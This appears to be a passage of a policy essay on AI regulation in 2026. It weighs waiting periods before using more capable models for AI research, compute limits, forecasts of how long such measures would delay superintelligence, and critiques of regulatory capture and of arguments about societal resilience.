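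Precise knowledge of the present hardly helps with a ten-year investment in computing, because the assumed rate of progress matters far more. Over ten years, a doubling time of seven months implies about 145,000-fold growth and a doubling time of 3.6 months implies about ten-billion-fold growth, and neither figure is a sensible basis for a budget.

Demand for computing is just as hard to project. If the cost of a task falls 13-fold in a year, total spending on it would fall by more than half if people did the task six times as often, but rise by about half if they did it 20 times as often. A government that wants its own computing power would do better to secure land, buildings and grid connections, which stay useful for decades, and buy chips in stages. The chips would need replacing several times in ten years anyway, since developers typically train new models on a chip design for only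 about two years.

### What Amodei's plan would require

The dispute over slowing AI development is partly about how much a government must know before it acts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside companies. He still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

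The most specific proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. A regulator would need to know when training ended, what staff used the model for and whether it was much more capable than the company's previous model. It would not need to know how many people use AI or how close AI is to matching humans in general.

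Deciding what counts as "much more capable" is the difficult part. METR can't reliably measure an improvement of 10% or 20%, but five successive improvements of 15% double the time horizon, and a company could release each one as a new version without triggering the wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

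Forecasters disagree about whether the delay would be worth much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is just slightly weaker. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other.

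Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate, using the same modelling, that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but according to Lifland's model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

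Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can agree whether a model is dangerous. They would still have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, and data on electricity use and chip sales don't show the difference. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, then seeking an international agreement. That position requires less precise knowledge of today's models, because it treats the danger as serious across the whole plausible range of their capabilities. But it requires much better knowledge of what Chinese developers are doing, since no agreement would last if either side could secretly break it.

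### Other positions on pacing and resilience

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Building these tools costs less than slowing down, so by the cost formula even a fairly small chance of needing them justifies the work. A government would need to know how far companies have automated AI research, and whether it could verify that another country was complying with a limit. It could decide later when to impose a limit.

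David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

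More accurate benchmarks would not resolve Sacks's objection. A government would need to know how much the rules would burden smaller rivals, and it would need evidence on the risks that did not come from the companies asking for the rules. In the plan's favour, it covers only companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). A waiting period would also most disadvantage the company with the strongest unreleased model, which may well be Anthropic. But rules that cover only today's leaders can still make it harder for other companies to join them.

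Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a government can tolerate a large error in its estimate of the time horizon, but it needs to know how quickly hospitals install security updates, which professions are changing how they work, and whether institutions can recover when an AI system fails.

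This argument is persuasive for office work, where firms take years to reorganise. It is weaker for hacking, because a few attackers can use a new ability without waiting for wider adoption. It may also be weaker inside AI companies, whose staff use new models before anyone else and have a strong incentive to reorganise around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. A government that accepts their view would still need to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, because developers can change how they work in months, while a hospital or a ministry may take years.
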